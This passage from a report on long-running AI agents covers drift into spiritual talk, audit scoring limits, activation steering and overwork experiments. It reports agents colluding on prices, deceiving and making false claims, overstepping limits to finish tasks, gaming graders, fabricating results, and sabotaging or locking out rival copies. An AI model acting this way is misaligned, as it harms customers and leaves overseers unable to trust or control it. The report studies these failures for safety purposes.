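The first entry, from August, is the most surprising. Anthropic tested Opus 4 again alongside Opus 4.1, using an auditor based on Opus 4 that held 1,160 simulated conversations with each model, lasting 24 to 64 turns. Spiritual declarations were rare, yet in May about 13% of certain audits of Opus 4 had reached the blissful state. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the tests or how Anthropic scored them. The May figure is a share of conversations, while the August result is an average of scores from 1 to 10. The starting instructions had also changed.

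Bowman attributed the 13% to auditors that finished early and filled the remaining turns with talk. By November 2025 Anthropic had let the auditor end a conversation when it chose and had switched it to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was less inclined to return the target's warm remarks. Anthropic says these changes probably lowered the spiritual scores of all models, which supports the view that much of the original 13% was idle reflection. The lower scores don't show how much, because Anthropic made both changes together and gives no separate count for either.

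Anthropic based its conclusion about Opus 4.5 on both the revised audit and targeted experiments to look for attractors. The model sometimes expressed awe or spiritual feelings, but in contexts where they were appropriate.

### What the audit scores can miss

Some of these models behaved differently elsewhere. Anthropic did not observe the blissful state in Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, but Sonnet 4.5 reached it in the dialogues of *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, and DJ Claude ran on Haiku 4.5 during its weeks of talk about eternity. In AI Village, Opus 4.5 wrote hundreds of thousands of fragments about its own continuation.

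These results are consistent with the audits. An auditor that stops when the topic is exhausted leaves out the empty turns in which Opus 4 seems to have become mystical, while a radio station or a fixed-length dialogue includes them. The audit scores are therefore informative about an agent whose harness lets it stop, but much less so about one whose harness keeps prompting it to continue.

An average score can also hide rare cases. Anthropic based the results for Opus 4.8 on about 2,600 investigations, many with several conversations. If one investigation in a thousand received the maximum score of 10 for spiritual behaviour and the rest received 1, the average would be 1.009, almost indistinguishable from the average for a model that never drifted. An operator would need to know how many investigations scored highly and what the agent was supposed to be doing in those cases.

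Data from real use also don't show whether newer models still drift into this kind of talk. Anthropic analysed 40,000 conversations with Opus 4.8 in its chat product and found positive emotion in 57.7% of them. Successfully helping a user explained 95.7% of those cases, and the other groups listed involved people's personal struggles and good news. The list does not include excited talk about consciousness, which had formed its own group in the early data on Opus 4. But at the earlier rate of about 0.03%, the sample would contain only about 12 such conversations. The analysis tool omits groups below a minimum size to protect privacy, so the behaviour could have continued at that rate without appearing in the results.

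The results from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, are more relevant to assigned work. About 73.5% of sessions were emotionally neutral. Another 23.9% were positive, almost always because a task had succeeded, and 2.3% were negative, mostly because of repeated failure. In programming, Claude's emotional tone mostly seems to depend on how well the task is going.

Conversations between copies of the same model would be a more sensitive test for drift, since 90 to 100% of them turned to consciousness with Opus 4. Anthropic's alignment and welfare assessments of Opus 4.1 report no such test, and the contents list for Opus 4.8 doesn't include one, so the rate for these models is unknown.

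OpenAI and Google do not appear to publish a comparable score. The dialogues in *Worldviews in Large Language Models* included Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, but both are small models, so their dialogues are weak evidence of how either company's strongest models behave.

### Keeping a model in character

*The Assistant Axis* (January 2026) describes a way to limit drift from inside a model. The researchers had three models answer questions in 275 roles. A model's internal activity at any point is a long list of numbers, which the researchers averaged for each role. They then subtracted the average across the roles from the average for the model's ordinary assistant replies. The difference, v, is the direction that separates the assistant from other characters. A new reply's position along it is h·v, where h is the activity during that reply.

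A similar direction existed in models without assistant training, where it favoured helpful human roles, such as consultant and coach, and suppressed spiritual ones. This may help explain why models that leave their usual role so often turn to mysticism. In their training text, mystics may already be far from helpful professionals, so a model that becomes less like a professional becomes more like a mystic. However, the paper did not test Claude, and the blissful conversations between copies of Claude remained friendly and agreeable, much like an assistant's.

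Coding conversations kept the models near the assistant end throughout, while philosophical conversations and those with emotionally vulnerable users moved them away from it. This is good news for companies that use agents mainly to write software. An agent that answers distressed customers may be at greater risk of drifting, even if nobody asks it about consciousness.

To limit the movement, the researchers set a floor, τ, based on the model's normal range and corrected any activity that fell below it:

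h′ = h + max(τ − h·v, 0) · v

Here v has length 1. If the floor is 10 and a reply falls to 7, the method adds 3 units in the assistant direction. If the reply is at 12, it adds nothing. With this floor in place, the models gave roughly half as many harmful responses when users tried to talk them into a different character, and their scores on standard ability tests barely changed.

The ability tests did not measure whether the limit makes a model worse at playing characters that people want it to play. Andon Labs asked its radio agents to develop personalities, and the limit might have made them all sound like customer service agents. Applying the limit also requires access to the model's internal activity, which a company that rents a model over the internet normally lacks. The researchers also did not test the limit on an agent that works for weeks and rereads its own notes.

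Anthropic tries to achieve similar stability by training Claude to have a character that fits its constitution, a document that sets out the values Claude should have. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview kept the same character more reliably than its less capable models when a situation was reworded. Opus 4.8 was also less swayed by leading questions about its circumstances. Its average rating differed by 0.35 points between interviews that pushed it towards positive answers and those that pushed it towards negative ones, compared with more than 0.9 for every earlier model tested. A model that resists leading questions should also be less likely to match a partner's growing excitement, although the interviews did not test that.

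How far this training generalises is less clear. Anthropic considers Opus 4.8 the most reliably safe and consistent of its publicly released models across tasks, but says it has no clear measure of whether the subtler parts of the model's character stay the same in unrelated tasks and settings. Its audit scores "character drift", defined as the loss of desirable traits during very long interactions. Anthropic judged Opus 4.8's overall character to be somewhat closer to its aims than Opus 4.7's. However, even a very long audit is much shorter than the months Claudius spent running a shop.

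### What repetitive work does to an agent's opinions

DJ Claude began talking about workers' rights after reading the news, so its radio run could not show whether tedious work alone would have had the same effect. Hall and Nguyen (2026) tested this in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* without giving their agents any political material. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, then another 320 to investigate the cause.

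Each agent learned that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarise a technical document according to strict rules. The experiment varied four conditions:

- **Work:** The manager either accepted the summary quickly with specific comments, or rejected adequate work through five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong.
- **Pay:** Credits were equal, or they were unequal because of performance, a coin flip, or a preference for a system operated by a human.
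- **Manager:** The manager was either respectful or curt.
- **Stakes:** The agent either heard nothing about consequences or learned that poor performers might be shut down and replaced.

These conditions combine in 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 32 ways, with an average of 115 sessions per combination. The agents then expressed political attitudes, wrote social media posts and left instructions for future agents.

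Agents that had done the repetitive work became more likely to question the legitimacy of the system they worked in. Some passed this attitude on in their instructions. A Gemini 3 Pro agent warned its successor about systems that enforce rules arbitrarily and told it to look for ways to appeal.

Unlike most cases of drift, this one has a comparison group. The agents had the same kind of task, so the difference in their opinions can be traced to how the manager treated their work. Hall and Nguyen do not claim that the agents were conscious or resentful. One explanation they mention is that models take on a character that fits the situation in their context, and human writing contains many complaints from people whose bosses reject everything they do.

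The experiment measured what agents said about their work, not whether they did it. Gemini ended the same note by advising the next agent to "simply execute the task as given". DJ Claude went further and tried to stop broadcasting, but it had worked for months and had a library of protest songs. A stronger test would give the experienced agents another job and compare the quality of their work with that of agents that had received fair treatment.

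Even so, the notes could cause trouble in a long-running system, because an agent that reads its predecessor's complaints at the start of every session begins with a grievance about events it didn't experience. In AI Village, Gemini 2.5 Pro's memory file had similarly preserved its suspicions. As a simple precaution, the harness could report exactly what is wrong whenever it rejects an agent's work, which would probably improve the work as well.

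### A simulated year in business

In early 2025, most agents in Vending-Bench lost control of an easy business within a few simulated months. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had earned $8,017 in the harder, year-long Vending-Bench 2 (*Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, 2026), about 46% more than the previous record of $5,478.

An agent can't earn that much if it closes its business in the third week or spends the summer writing to the FBI, so the result is good evidence that a model can stay on a job for a simulated year. It is little evidence about the agent's language, since an agent could fill its notes with spiritual writing and still order enough stock. An owner, though, has more reason to care about the earnings than about the notes.

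The same summary links the success to Opus 4.6's greater motivation to win at any cost. The model colluded on prices, deceived others and made false claims. A real owner could not defend this conduct, and might have to repay some of that $8,017 to customers or explain it to a regulator. The agents of early 2025 had failed in a different way, by giving up on the business.

Other models besides Opus 4.6 also collude. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of three to eight agents sold the same goods in a simulated market, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and those that couldn't communicate directly matched each other's public prices to the penny. Seymour Cash and Claudius had used computing time on their private channel to exchange congratulations about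 eternity. The agents in the simulated market stayed on task, but their collusion would have made customers pay more.

More recent models also complete long pieces of technical work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that a tester of the model finished moving 680,000 lines of code to a new system in less than a day. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a 30-hour run in which the model translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. These examples show that a model can work unattended for a day without ending in philosophy if the task supplies a steady stream of concrete problems, but they do not show how often such runs succeed, because a company chooses its best examples for a launch.

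### Agents that try too hard

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which agents had acted outside the limits of a test or an assignment. In many cases the agent had pursued its task too hard. Partly because of these disclosures, Anthropic raised its assessment of the alignment risk posed by its models from "very low" to "low".

*The alignment problem is upstream of the model* reports that Mythos Preview overstepped its limits in about 0.05% of training episodes, and that in the cases observed it did so only to complete its assigned task. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used a model to summarise several hundred thousand training transcripts and look for surprising or concerning behaviour. It found no clear case of a deceptive or highly surprising action that was not at least roughly aimed at solving the task. In about 0.1% of episodes, however, Opus 4.8 tried to work out what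 would satisfy a grader, even when that differed from the task's instructions.

This is some of the best evidence that drift has become a minor problem compared with overreach, but it comes from training, where drift should be less likely. Training tasks usually have a clear end and a score, and a model that writes verse instead of code gets no reward. An agent looking after a quiet shop at night has no clear end to its task and no score. The reviewers were also searching mainly for dangerous conduct, so they might have overlooked harmless digressions.

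Overreach is worse than philosophical drift because each incident can do more harm. Its rate of 0.05% of training episodes is close to the 0.03% of early Opus 4 conversations that contained excited talk about consciousness, although training episodes and conversations are different units. When an agent writes about the cosmos instead of doing its work, the operator can usually restart it. An agent that exceeds its authority may change a system or send information that other people depend on, and the operator may not be able to reverse the effect.

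Ordinary mistakes are another large source of unreliability. Anthropic describes five examples of Opus 4.8 falling short of human researchers. Their labels include fabrication, ignored corrections, skipped easy checks, and failure to follow instructions. None is labelled as drift. Anthropic chose the examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often these failures happen, but they resemble the invented contacts and false reports of success in AI Village.

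Models still get stuck on small decisions. In one of Opus 4.8's training transcripts, the model repeatedly declared its choice of web addresses "FINAL", changed its mind, swore, and started again. The wording resembles Seymour Cash's series of ultimate final confirmations, but every line was about the assigned code. Such outbursts became less common by the end of training. A monitor that looked only for mystical vocabulary would have missed this loop, but a limit on repeated decisions could catch both this kind and the mystical kind.

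Anthropic's tests have begun to reflect these priorities. For Opus 5.5, the company added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. It reports that the model is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or outside its boundaries. Impossible tasks also help researchers study drift, because both the "nuclear payment" crisis and Gemini 2.5 Pro's plea for help came after the agent met an obstacle it could not remove.

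### When many agents work together

Rare drift could still matter to a company that runs very large teams of agents without supervision. Even if none of the 2,600 investigations of Opus 4.8 contained spiritual drift, which is more than Anthropic claims, the true rate could be as high as about 0.12%. That is the 95% upper limit under a common rule for zero observed cases, which divides 3 by the number of trials. At that rate, 1,000 agents each doing one job as long as an investigation would produce about one episode. The real uncertainty is greater, because the investigations reused about 1,300 scenarios and a company's jobs may be nothing like them.

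One such episode would do little damage if the agent worked alone. The danger is that other agents will accept what it writes, as the agents in AI Village accepted o3's imaginary contact list. Anthropic warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might combine into unwanted results across a system.

Copies of one model are also likely to fail in the same way. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave the same name to their version of a programming project. In another, several agents that could write fiction about anything gave their first story the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission". If a certain kind of rejection, or waiting with nothing to do, leads one copy to drift, it may have the same effect on hundreds of others in the same position. Calculations that treat the agents as independent would then underestimate the chance of a large failure.

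Anthropic's examples of actual failures in groups of agents are practical. Agents sharing a limited job-processing system flooded it with 2.4 million requests in one run, of which it accepted 117. In another experiment, three copies of a model had to convert the same software into three different programming languages, and none knew at the start that the others existed. They soon assumed the others were deliberately obstructing them and began sabotaging each other's work. Gemini 2.5 Pro had similarly blamed an imaginary adversary for trouble with its computer, but these copies had real rivals, and each one's sabotage gave the others more evidence of hostility.

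Newer models handled this conflict better. Mythos 5 ended in a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled after four hours. But some of the more capable models locked out their rivals before reaching a truce.

Teams can also stay productive for a long time. Anthropic gave 45 agents running on Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws at a roughly constant rate. Agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. This gave the team regular facts from outside its own conversation, which Seymour and Claudius had lacked overnight.

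It is less certain that one agent still on task could bring a drifting team back to work. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision to make. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were split among individual members. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. An agent that noticed the others had abandoned the job would face a similar problem, because it would have to persuade a group that already agreed. Anthropic expects agents outside its experiments to act less alike, since they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models.
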